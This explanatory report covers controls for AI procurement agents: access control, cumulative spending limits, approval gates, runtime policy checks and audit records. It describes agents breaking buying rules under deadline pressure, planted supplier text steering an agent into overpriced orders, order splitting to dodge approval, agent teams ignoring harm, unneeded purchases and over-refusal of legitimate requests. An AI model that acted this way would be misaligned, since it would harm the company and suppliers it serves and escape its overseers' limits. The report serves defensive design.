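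In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from the goods. The buyer has the harder calculation because it must estimate sales under uncertain demand, while the seller only compares the payment with its cost. The agents often argued confidently when they accepted these terms, so a persuasive explanation in the record is not evidence that the arithmetic is right.

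The flagship models agreed to no loss-making contracts when they negotiated with copies of themselves. When flagships from different providers met, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Even a low rate can matter at scale. If the manufacturer's agent negotiated all 10,000 orders a year and had the middle models' rate of 0.6%, about 60 contracts a year would lose money for either the manufacturer or the supplier. Software can calculate the profit on a proposed contract before anyone accepts it, and Liang and Xu consider this check essential for the weaker models.

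## What should an agent be allowed to see, do and spend?

A company can instruct its agent never to place an order above EUR 1,000, or it can give the agent an account that cannot place one. The instruction only makes such an order less likely, while the restricted account prevents it however the agent responds to its instructions. In the experiment reported in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as a procurement bot helping colleagues choose a toner supplier. Its compliance with a written rule fell from 100% to 34% in one condition, where the instructions described an audit as unlikely and put the fine at $2,400.

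Access control means deciding who may read which data and use which tools, and enforcing that decision. Its guiding rule, least privilege, is that each user or agent gets only the access its task requires.

### From identity to revocation

The manufacturer first registers its agent under a name that no employee or other program uses. In the same register, it records which employee is responsible for the agent, here the purchasing manager, and how much of her authority she has delegated to it.

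When the agent starts work on the bearings, it has to authenticate, which means proving that it is the registered agent. An employee would type a password, but a program normally signs its messages with a secret cryptographic key. Other systems can verify the signature without having the key.

The manufacturer's identity server then issues a token, a short signed text that states what its holder may do and until when. The token for this purchase might give the agent fifteen minutes to read the three quotes and the price list for bearings and to write a draft order, but no access to the toner contract.

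Each system checks the agent's token before carrying out a request. If the agent requests the toner contract, which its token doesn't cover, the contract database rejects the request, whatever justification the model produces.

The manufacturer must also be able to withdraw access. When the purchase is complete or somebody notices a strange order, it cancels the token and, if necessary, suspends the agent's identity. A cancellation can take time to reach every system, so the token's short life limits the damage. Even so, an agent that sends an order every ten seconds could send ninety before a fifteen-minute token expires.

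### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that skips most of these steps to launch a procurement agent on a tight deadline. To save work, the team reuses a service account (an account for programs instead of people) that has broad purchasing permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed delegated authority, contracts awarded without competition and others renewed at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while trying to correct data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically.

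The incident is invented, but a shared account would make each part of it possible. Such an account has every permission that any of its programs needs. Its records do not show which program placed an order, and the company cannot close it to stop one program without stopping the others.

Giving the agent an employee's login can be worse. If the purchasing manager lends it hers, the agent can write the EUR 6,200 order for the bearings and then approve it in her name. The ordering system would record two proper steps without showing whether she or the agent took them, and she could later deny taking either.

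*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on public comments and talks with companies. It reports that people often share their own credentials with agents, and that developers often give agents keys that stay valid for a long time. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. One existing remedy ties a token to a separate key that only the legitimate program holds, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

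### What NIST has proposed, and what it has left open

NIST's plans for agents are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) outlines a possible project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper lists six standards or groups of standards, most of which predate AI agents.

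| Standard | Its use for an agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Issue cryptographic identities to running programs |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on proof of who a user or agent is |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Issue the tokens that grant access |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects the agent to tools and data, and uses OAuth for access |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across many systems |
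| Next Generation Access Control | Expresses detailed rules about who may do what with which data |

These standards cover every step from registration to revocation, but they don't determine what the permissions should be. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can establish least privilege when it can't fully predict, at deployment, what an agent will do. They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, how it can act on a person's behalf, and whether its permissions can change when the agent gains new tools.

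The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, wrote to NIST in March, warning that people expect finer control over agents' access than companies' current systems provide.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting tokens from misuse. They advise federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). NIST published a second blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarises the comments and invites further feedback. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity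 centre, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's new term for AI.) The centre still has to write the project description and plans to publish a practical guide later.

Even the finished guide may leave gaps for purchasing. The concept paper lists office work, security and software development as possible uses. Its first phase does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, which could include a supplier's sales agent.

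### Least privilege when the next step is unknown

It is hard to predict what an agent will need to do to complete a purchase. A bearing supplier might ask about shaft tolerances, and the answer might be in an engineering drawing that the agent has no permission to read. The manufacturer buying the bearings could give the agent access to all its drawings in advance, but that would be far more access than most purchases require.

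SpruceID, which sells identity software, suggested an alternative in its comments to NIST. When the agent needs something beyond its permissions, it sends a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request must make sense on its own, so that the approver can decide later without reading the whole exchange. For the bearings, the agent might ask to read drawing B-12 for one hour to answer a question from a named supplier.

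This works as long as such requests are rare. NIST compares agents that ask too often with attackers who bombard people with login notifications until someone approves one. It also warns that an agent can use a request for help to ask for an employee's password. A person can reduce the interruptions by approving a plan in advance, such as getting quotes from three approved suppliers and answering their technical questions.

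An approval should cover only the transaction it was given for. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol, gives the example of an agent that may pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, which the person it acts for has the authority to approve. Her approval applies only to that payment, and the agent's next proposal is subject to the same two limits.

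Purchasing is more predictable than NIST's question suggests. Although nobody can foresee what a supplier will write, a buyer can respond in only a few ways, and the manufacturer can set permissions for each one.

### Permissions for the manufacturer's agent

IMDA distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it, as does the table for the manufacturer's agent. The table is an illustration, and another company might reasonably choose differently.

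| Item | The agent may see | The agent may do | Left to people or other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | Approval status, products, delivery history | Suggest a correction | Buyers vet suppliers and edit the records |
| Rival quotes | Quotes for the current request, after the closing date | Extract and compare the terms | A buyer decides whether to reveal a rival's price |
| Contract data | Prices and terms for the requested goods | Read only | Buyers and lawyers change contracts |
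| Messages to suppliers | Messages about the current request | Send requests for quotation and answer questions | A buyer sends anything that could count as acceptance |
| Draft orders | Its own drafts | Create, edit and delete them | The ordering system checks each draft |
| Sent orders | Status of its own orders | Send orders up to EUR 1,000 to approved suppliers, within total limits | The manager approves larger orders |
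| Bank details | Nothing | Nothing | Two employees verify and enter every change |
| Payment | Whether the company has paid an invoice | Nothing | The accounts department pays |

The table uses the human buyer's EUR 1,000 limit from the earlier example, but the right limit for an agent may be different. With these permissions, the agent could prepare the EUR 6,200 order for bearings but could not send it.

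Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent that compares quotes has to see all three prices, and an agent that answers suppliers has to send messages. If one agent does both in the same session, a supplier may get it to reveal a competitor's price by asking a clever question. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, recommends keeping a separate working context for each outside party. The session that writes to the first supplier would then contain nothing about the other two. A buyer who wants to use a rival's price in the negotiation can add a target price to that session.

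Reid and colleagues also describe a way for an agent to work with data it never sees. The agent writes a placeholder, and separate software replaces it with the real value when sending the document to an authorised recipient. If a supplier's form requires the manufacturer's account number, the agent can complete the form without having that number in its context.

NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials elsewhere in the company and use them to gain more access than its permissions allow. The manufacturer therefore has to remove old keys and passwords from the files the agent can reach, as well as limiting the agent's own account.

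### A limit that changed during the negotiation

A spending limit can fail even after the company has corrected it. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. Technical problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, the employee responsible realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent read its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

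The company entered $20,000 by mistake and corrected it in time, but the purchase went wrong because the agent's copy of the limit was out of date. A long-lived token or an agent's memory can cause the same problem if it contains the old limit. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of failure, in which a sourcing agent inherits notes from earlier sessions, some of them obsolete. The agent's instructions describe the notes as generally reliable, as a company's own instructions might.

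Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation before it commits to the final deal, and that the marketplace could allow a cooling-off period. Both would help, but the company would be relying on the agent to ask and on an outside firm to allow the cooling-off period. The company is safer if its own ordering system checks the current limit at the moment of commitment and refuses any order above it. This works only if every acceptance has to pass through the ordering system, because an agent that can click "accept" on the marketplace's own website can bypass the check.

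The check must also read the price from the order itself. If the agent supplies the price separately, a mistaken or manipulated agent could report $9,000 for a $14,000 order. The payment software in *TrustBound* (2026), for example, rejects a signed $200 checkout that arrives with a separate statement that the price is $1.

### Forty orders below the cap

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) describe another hypothetical case in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. An agent may spend up to INR 50,000 (Indian rupees) per order. Somebody has planted text in a supplier's catalogue that influences the agent when it reads the page. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the company's monthly review. A fresh check of each order would not have helped, because every order is within the cap.

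If each order reaches the cap, the company spends INR 2,000,000. The goods would cost about INR 1,667,000 at market prices (2,000,000 ÷ 1.2), so the company overpays by about INR 333,000. That is more than six times the cap, so the cap does not limit the company's total loss.

A cumulative limit caps the company's total loss. If the company had also limited the agent to INR 500,000 a month, the agent would have had to stop after ten orders, and the company would have overpaid by about INR 83,000. At a markup of 20%, the overpayment can never exceed one sixth of the cumulative limit, however many orders the agent places. If the supplier delivers nothing, the company can lose up to the full limit.

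A spending limit's period matters as well as its amount. A daily limit high enough for normal business would probably not stop forty orders spread over a month, because they come to only about two per working day. It is useful against a sudden burst. If the manufacturer normally places forty small orders a day at an average of EUR 250, it spends EUR 10,000 a day on them and might set the daily limit at EUR 15,000. Without that limit, 300 mistaken orders of nearly EUR 1,000 each could commit it to spending almost EUR 300,000 in a morning.

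The manufacturer needs a monthly spending limit for each supplier to contain gradual losses. If a glove supplier normally receives EUR 2,000 a month, a limit of EUR 3,000 would stop a planted text from diverting much of the budget to that supplier. The limits will also block some genuine orders, for instance when a plant shutdown requires many spare parts at once, and someone will have to raise the limit for that month.

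Cumulative limits cannot detect an excessive price. For that, software has to compare each price with earlier purchases or other offers.

#### Order splitting

Cumulative limits also prevent an agent from splitting a large order to avoid approval. If the agent divided the bearings into seven orders of about EUR 886, the second order would bring the total to EUR 1,772 and go to the manager. The software has to add up orders by the engineer's request rather than by agent or supplier. Otherwise the agent could avoid the limit by using a second supplier, or two agents could each use a separate allowance.

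In human purchasing, contract values can cluster just below an approval limit. *Recurrent losers* (2026) examines public works contracts in the Philippines for firms that repeatedly lose to the same competitors, a possible sign of sham bids. In the markets with the most extensive networks of such firms, 20% of contracts during the most recent Congress had budgets within 5% below an approval limit, compared with 10% in markets without such relationships. Larger contracts may explain part of the difference, and the figures don't prove that anybody split or trimmed a contract. The manufacturer can also check for clustering by counting how many of its agent's orders fall between EUR 950 and EUR 1,000.

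#### Two orders at the same moment

A cumulative limit can fail if two orders arrive together. Elsewhere in the *Provable Authority* example, the agent has $5,000 left for the month when two proposals for $4,000 each arrive at the same time. If the software checks both against the balance before it records either, both pass, and the agent spends $3,000 too much. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of deals between companies' agents, identifies the same danger in checking a balance before reserving the money.

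The remedy is to make the check and the reservation a single step that no other order can interrupt. The first proposal then reserves $4,000, and the second fails because only $1,000 remains. *TrustBound* uses a spending ledger that works this way for every payment attempt.

Cancelled work creates another problem, because the agent may already have spent the money. If a task has claimed $300 of a $500 travel budget and the company then withdraws the allowance, *TrustBound* keeps the $300 reserved, and the software cannot yet release it automatically. This is inconvenient but safe, since releasing the money would let the agent spend the same $300 twice. These designs are proposals and early software, and the figures come from worked examples, but the arithmetic would be the same in any purchasing system.

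### Does a second agent count as segregation of duties?

The manufacturer could have one agent choose the supplier and another check the order. On an organisation chart, this looks like segregation of duties. Segregation of duties protects a company because no one person has all the access needed to complete a transaction, and a second person with independent judgment reviews it.

A second agent can provide the first kind of protection if it has its own identity and permissions. Suppose the agent that reads suppliers' messages cannot send orders. It passes only a part number, quantity, price and supplier to a second agent, which never sees the messages. Text planted in a message would then have no direct route to the agent that can spend money. This separation reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the first agent might still pass on a bad choice in the correct format.

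Independent judgment is harder to get from a second agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and set-up about thirty times. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager agent, which divided the work, and eight coding agents.

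The teams' software was usually less safe than the single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from its results on another task.

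Srinivasan and colleagues then tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review one another, and having the manager agent review everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is the most relevant result for a company that wants one agent to check another's orders.

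The main explanation for the sepsis result was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, and when they noticed harm they more often ignored it or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. The link was weaker in the news task. In purchasing, the equivalent would be a team in which one agent compares the quotes correctly and another fills in the order correctly, but neither checks whether the bearings fit the conveyor.

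In the most reliable remedy, the manager agent wrote a document stating the safety requirements, and one coding agent became responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. A similar arrangement worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, with the responsible agent outside the normal chain of delegation.

Copying this remedy directly would conflict with the principle of least privilege. An agent that can change anything in a purchase has the concentration of power that segregation of duties is meant to prevent. A compromise would be a checking agent that can read the whole purchase and hold an order but cannot write or send one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and their tasks did not involve purchasing or dishonest participants. Their teams also shared one workspace, so the results concern review among agents and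 provide little evidence about the value of separate permissions.

Two agents that run on the same model should therefore not count as two people, although giving them separate permissions is still worthwhile. The manufacturer can keep real segregation of duties more simply by giving agents only one of the four duties. The engineer requests the bearings, the agent prepares the order, the warehouse staff confirm the delivery, and the accounts department pays.

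## Which buying rules can software enforce?

Permissions limit which actions the manufacturer's agent can take, but the agent can still break a buying rule with a permitted action. For example, an agent that may send orders up to EUR 1,000 can send a EUR 300 order to a supplier the company dropped last week. To stop that order, software has to check it before the agent sends it. Because the purchasing policy is written for people, someone must first turn it into runtime checks that a computer can evaluate.

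### From a policy sentence to a check

In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) proposes writing each rule as a "control tuple", a list of seven parts. One of his examples is the rule that only approved suppliers may receive purchase orders.

| Part | Question | Approved-supplier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who is acting? | The procurement agent |
| Action | What is it trying to do? | Create a purchase order |
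| Resource | What does the action affect? | The supplier record named in the order |
| Condition | What must be true? | The supplier is on the approved list |
| Decision | What does the software do? | Allow or deny the order |
| Evidence | What does the software store? | A signed record of the decision |
| Owner | Who is responsible for the rule? | The procurement department |

Other rules can have the software pass the action to a person, rewrite it, or let it through and only log it.

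Filling in the table exposes gaps in the original sentence, which does not specify whether the supplier must be approved when it quotes or when the order goes out, or whether the rule covers changes to an existing order. A programmer has to settle these questions in advance rather than case by case, as a human buyer would.

The check runs between the model and the ordering system. When the model produces a command to create an order, the software reads the supplier number from the command and looks it up in the register. It then passes the command on or returns an error. After an error, the model can try something else. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that models repeated a blocked call less than 1.1% of the time in tests of rules about the order and number of tool calls.

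Many rules have the same form, so a company can reuse templates. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) starts from templates such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". Once someone chooses a transfer tool, its amount field and a limit of $500, the template becomes a working check.

### Four questions to ask about each rule

Some rules cannot become runtime checks at all. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, propose four questions for sorting them:

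1. Can software observe the event before or as it happens?
2. Is the rule clear enough for software to decide?
3. Can software intervene early enough to help, without defeating the task?
4. Can the company prove later whether the rule held?

If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the rule is a candidate for a runtime check. If any of those answers is no but the fourth is yes, the company should rely mainly on audits. A rule whose meaning people dispute needs human judgement, and some other rules can only be handled in the system's design. The table applies the test to five rules from the two papers. The EUR 5,000 threshold is Koch's example.

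| Rule | Result | What the manufacturer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | Runtime check | Look up the supplier before sending the order |
| A person approves purchases above EUR 5,000 | Runtime check, with later audit | Hold the order at an approval gate |
| The agent can reach only the systems it needs | System design, plus runtime checks | Restrict its account and refuse other requests |
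| Supplier ranking is fair | Human judgement and later audit | Review rankings and suppliers' complaints |
| Every action is traceable and replayable | Recording at runtime, audit later | Store the data and test whether a purchase can be reconstructed |

Software can easily enforce the approval rule. The order for bearings includes its price, so the software can check that EUR 6,200 is above the EUR 5,000 threshold and hold the order before the supplier sees it. Replayability is harder to judge before the order is sent. Software can block an order until a record is stored, but only a later attempt to reconstruct the purchase shows whether the record was good enough.

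Fair ranking fails the second question. "Fair" could mean that equal offers get equal scores, that new firms have a real chance, or that nobody gains by answering first. If the company defined it as "the lowest price wins", software could enforce that perfectly, but the bearings order would go to the unvetted firm that quoted EUR 5,900, which is probably not what the policy's author meant. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule like this.

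He instead suggests designing the ranking method carefully, auditing it periodically and sending exceptions to people. Suppliers should also get an explanation that they can contest. Software can still enforce narrower fairness rules, such as hiding suppliers' names or shuffling the quotes before the agent compares them.

Both papers propose designs without testing them. Koch and Wellbrock acknowledge that assigning a rule to a category involves judgement, and nobody has yet measured how often two people would choose the same category. They also predict that rules passing the first three questions will benefit more from runtime checks than from instructions in a prompt. Other researchers have run experiments relevant to that prediction.

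### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a runtime check that can allow an action, refuse it, or suspend it until a person decides. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives an example in which purchases above 1,000,000 need the finance director's approval. When a request arrives for an order worth 1,500,000, the software extracts the requester, action, order number and amount. It finds that the amount exceeds the limit and suspends the work until the director has decided.

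For the bearings, the gate would store the complete order and the agent's progress, then send the order to the purchasing manager. If she approves it, the gate compares the stored order with the one it is about to release. If the supplier has since added EUR 250 for freight, the two don't match and she has to decide again.

The gate also needs a reliable way to confirm that the manager approved. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into checks. It accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages, so an agent's claim to have the manager's approval has no effect. Each approval can be used only once, so if an order fails to send, the agent needs a new approval to try again. This is inconvenient when the network is unreliable, but it stops an agent from using one approval for a series of different attempts.

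The checking software can break down. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends blocking actions by default when this happens, at least where regulation requires the control. The manufacturer would then need a backup system or a way for buyers to place urgent orders by hand.

### Instructions, reasoning and outside checks

The easiest way to apply a rule is to write it in the agent's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this a "Pretty Please" request and advises against it wherever a company can define the rule precisely enough for software to enforce.

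How well such a request works depends on the circumstances. The toner experiment in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* tested twelve models, most of them open-weight. The rule required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, and certified toner cost nearly twice as much. When the rule was a plain command and the instructions added no pressure to break it, compliance ranged from 83% to 100%. When the instructions merely mentioned the regulation, described enforcement as weak and included a message about an urgent deadline, every model complied 9% of the time or less. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of the user's request fully restored compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. This weakness matters because urgent requests are routine in purchasing.

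Shang and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud division, tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, on simulated business systems. Half the requests called for an action that would break a policy rule. The model carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of these cases when the policy was left out of its prompt, and in 13% to 15% when it was included. With the policy included, the model also refused about 9% of the legitimate requests. Every forbidden action used a tool the model was permitted to use, so checking tool permissions would not have prevented them.

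*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies more on the model. Before each important action, the agent retrieves the relevant rules, reasons about them in writing, and then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a person. The researchers added this step to Flowr, their supermarket supply system, and ran four scenarios ten times each. The agent decided correctly in 38 of 40 runs, and the step added an average of 0.65 seconds per action.

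In one of the errors, the model reached the wrong conclusion about a $45,000 order that exceeded a $10,000 approval limit, even though it had found the right rule and noticed the conflict. One error in ten runs is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, so the experiment is little help in estimating how often this would happen. But the model failed to compare two numbers correctly, which ordinary software does every time. Bandara and colleagues argue that reasoning generalises better to situations the rule-writers did not foresee. This is plausible, but they ran no outside check for comparison. They recommend adding one where a company needs certainty.

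Two experiments measured outside checks in simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agents had to follow long written policies on matters such as cancellations and refunds. The policy was in the agent's prompt throughout both experiments, so the figures measure what the check added.

| Experiment | Measure | Prompt only | Prompt and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% |
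| Yu and colleagues, shop | Changes that broke a rule | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, shop | Tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, shop | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Yu and colleagues used a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, which partly explains the high violation rates. The airline figure without the check falls to 36.8% if the policy is read less strictly, so that one confirmation from the customer may cover several changes. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) used stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and found smaller gains in completed tasks.

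The checks did not make the agents less useful in these tests, mainly because an agent can still find a permitted solution after a refusal. Without a check, the ordering tool may accept the forbidden action and report success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found many such silent failures in the same airline simulation. Hand-written checks raised the success rate of an older model, GPT-4o-mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%.

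Outside checks suit rules that have been stated exactly. For rules that exist only in prose, a company can have a second model judge each proposed action. Shang and colleagues trained such a model, and it let a forbidden action through in about 8% of the risky cases and blocked 6% to 7% of the legitimate ones. That is better than relying on the prompt alone, but these error rates would be hard to justify for an exact rule like "no more than EUR 1,000".

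### Badly translated rules and false blocks

Unlike a model, an outside check applies its rule the same way every time, so a faulty rule fails every time. In Yu and colleagues' shop simulation, 21 of the 40 violations that got through concerned two policy clauses the system had never turned into rules.

Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from the policy documents, then tested the drafts with ordinary software. The software repaired or rejected 29 of 79 drafts for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. One draft turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the customer had been identified. A similar purchasing rule would block all contact with unapproved suppliers, including requests for the documents needed to approve them.

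Other faults appear only when the rule is applied to actual cases. In a third simulation, a telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The draft rule instead banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are needed. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations through the rule, which would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

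The manufacturer can do the same with last year's orders. This works because a fixed check returns the same result whether it runs before or after an action, as *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) confirmed on 2,975 tool calls. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a further trial in which the new rule flags live actions without blocking them.

Even a correctly translated rule can block legitimate tasks. In a banking simulation where attackers planted instructions, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. No payment reached the attacker's account, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. For example, the rule blocked a bill payment that a user had requested because the account number appeared only on the bill. In a related test, a stricter set of rules from Palumbo and colleagues cut successful attacks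 from 14.1% to 0.9% and completed tasks from 83.7% to 62.5%. Sourcing has the same difficulty because finding a new supplier means acting on details from an unfamiliar company's website or email.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Suppose the manufacturer requires three quotes for any purchase above EUR 5,000, and the agent proposes the EUR 6,200 order for bearings. The order is acceptable if the agent has collected three quotes, but not if it has collected only one. Software that examines only the order cannot tell how many quotes the agent collected, because the order looks the same either way.

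Kaptein and colleagues define a rule of this kind as a function of four things:

violation score = f(agent, steps so far, proposed action, shared records)

The score runs from 0 (no violation) to 1 (certain violation). The shared records hold facts about other agents' work, which matter when one agent collects the quotes and another places the order. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, so it can forbid an agent from sending orders but cannot allow an order only after three quotes have been collected. A prompt can state this condition, but the agent may still violate it.

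The software can keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole history before each action. The summary might include the number of valid quotes for the request, the time of the last approval and the time of the last change to the order. The software can then enforce the three-quote rule by checking that there are at least three valid quotes, and a rule that approval must follow the final change by comparing the two times.

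Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to use. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from several rules into the probability that an action breaks at least one of them. If three rules each score 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49, so the software might block an order that no single rule would have stopped. The calculation also assumes that the scores are real probabilities, and companies do not yet have the data needed for that. Most buying rules can avoid these problems by giving only 0 or 1.

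The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such software. Palumbo and colleagues' system provides some practical support. It records which earlier messages and results could have influenced an action and uses that history in its rules. Its decisions typically took less than a millisecond in the customer-service tests.

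The manufacturer's checks should also run on the new total whenever an order changes. Otherwise, an agent could avoid a limit that applies only to new orders by placing an order for EUR 950 and then raising it to EUR 1,400. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found a similar pattern among human buyers in Colombian public procurement, where the law allows additions of up to half a contract's initial value. Contracts bunched just below the tender threshold received additions in 48.9% of cases, compared with 44.1% for contracts just above it.

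### Automatic checks on price and profit

Software needs a reference price to check whether a price is reasonable, because a spending limit does not show this. If the manufacturer last paid EUR 150 per bearing and allows a 5% increase, software can hold any order priced above EUR 157.50 per bearing. The current price of EUR 155 passes. If a catalogue charged 20% above the market price, the software would hold the first order, provided the reference price did not come from the same catalogue.

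If the software compares each price with the last one paid, a supplier can raise its price by 4% each time without triggering the check. After ten increases, the price would be 48% higher (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48). A contract price or the previous year's average is a more stable reference. New items have no price history, so the software can compare rival quotes or pass the order to a buyer.

Checks should cover whether a purchase is needed, as well as its price. In a trial described in *Anchor* (2026), GPT-5.5 found that existing stock would cover an order and then created a purchase anyway. Software could have compared the requested quantity with the stock. For purchases that are needed, *Anchor* recommends checking the supplier's price, the quantity and the expected arrival date on the saved order form before confirming it.

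A profit check suits goods that a company resells. In Liang and Xu's negotiation experiment, it would have rejected the $4,700 contract, on which a buyer with high demand should expect to lose $140. The check's reliability depends on the sales forecast. If demand turns out to average 40 units, sales at $60 each bring in at most $2,400, and a $3,480 contract that passed the check loses at least $1,080. The bearings earn no revenue of their own, so the manufacturer would compare their cost with the maintenance budget instead.

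There is little direct evidence on price and profit checks. The closest evidence comes from the amount limits in Shang and colleagues' tests, but a fixed limit is simpler than a reference price that someone has to maintain.

### An outdated record and a blocked emergency

Koch and Wellbrock describe two ways a sound rule can fail. In the first, the agent uses an old supplier record and sends a valid-looking order to a firm that is no longer approved. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads the register on Monday and finds the glove supplier approved. On Tuesday a buyer removes the firm because its insurance has expired. On Wednesday the agent sends an order for EUR 400 using Monday's record. The task looks complete, and the order contains no sign of the mistake.

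This happens because the company attached the check to the search for suppliers instead of the sending of the order. As with a changed spending limit, the ordering system should check the live register immediately before sending an order, and refuse to send it if the register can't be reached. The register may still be wrong because nobody noticed the expired insurance. If each approval has an end date, it lapses unless someone renews it.

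Rules also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) includes a case in which a written procedure still gave a purchasing threshold of $50,000 after a new policy had cut it to $25,000. An agent that followed the procedure would break the policy. The company needs one official version of each rule that supplies the numbers for both the written procedure and the runtime check.

The second failure comes from a rule that is too rigid, such as one that blocks every supplier outside the approved catalogue. Suppose a factory's conveyor breaks down on a Saturday and only an unvetted firm can deliver bearings the same day. The software correctly applies the rule and denies the order, and the factory stands idle until Monday. Employees who go through this once will look for a way around the system.

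In Koch's terms, the rule's decision in this case should be to pass the order to a person instead of denying it. The exception could cover one purchase, up to a stated amount, with approval from a manager on call. The agent must not be able to declare the emergency itself, because models resisted deadline pressure poorly in the toner experiment, and a supplier's email marked "urgent" must not count as a declaration. The maintenance engineer would report the breakdown in the company's own system, and the gate would check for that report before offering the exception. A buyer would vet the supplier on Monday, before the agent could order from it again.

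## What must be recorded about each action?

People with questions about a purchase were usually not present when the agent made it, so they depend on what the company stored. An action record is the evidence of a single action. An audit trail is the set of linked records from which someone can reconstruct a purchase.

To check whether the bearings order followed the rules, an auditor needs to know whether the supplier was on the approved list that day, who approved the EUR 6,200 and whether that person had the authority. She also needs some assurance that the records include every order, because she can't check an order that left no record. The firm that quoted EUR 5,900 and lost wants to know why the agent passed it over and whether the agent read its quote correctly. An engineer looking for a fault needs the most detail, including the model's version, its instructions and the result of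 every tool call.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends starting with the claim a company will want to prove. "A person approves large orders" is too vague to check. The claim should specify the rule and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check it, who writes those records, and how they would show whether the claim is true. For example, the manufacturer might claim that a manager approved every agent order above EUR 1,000 in February before it was sent. To prove this, the approval gate's log would have to match the ordering system's list of sent orders.

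### The action-evidence bundle

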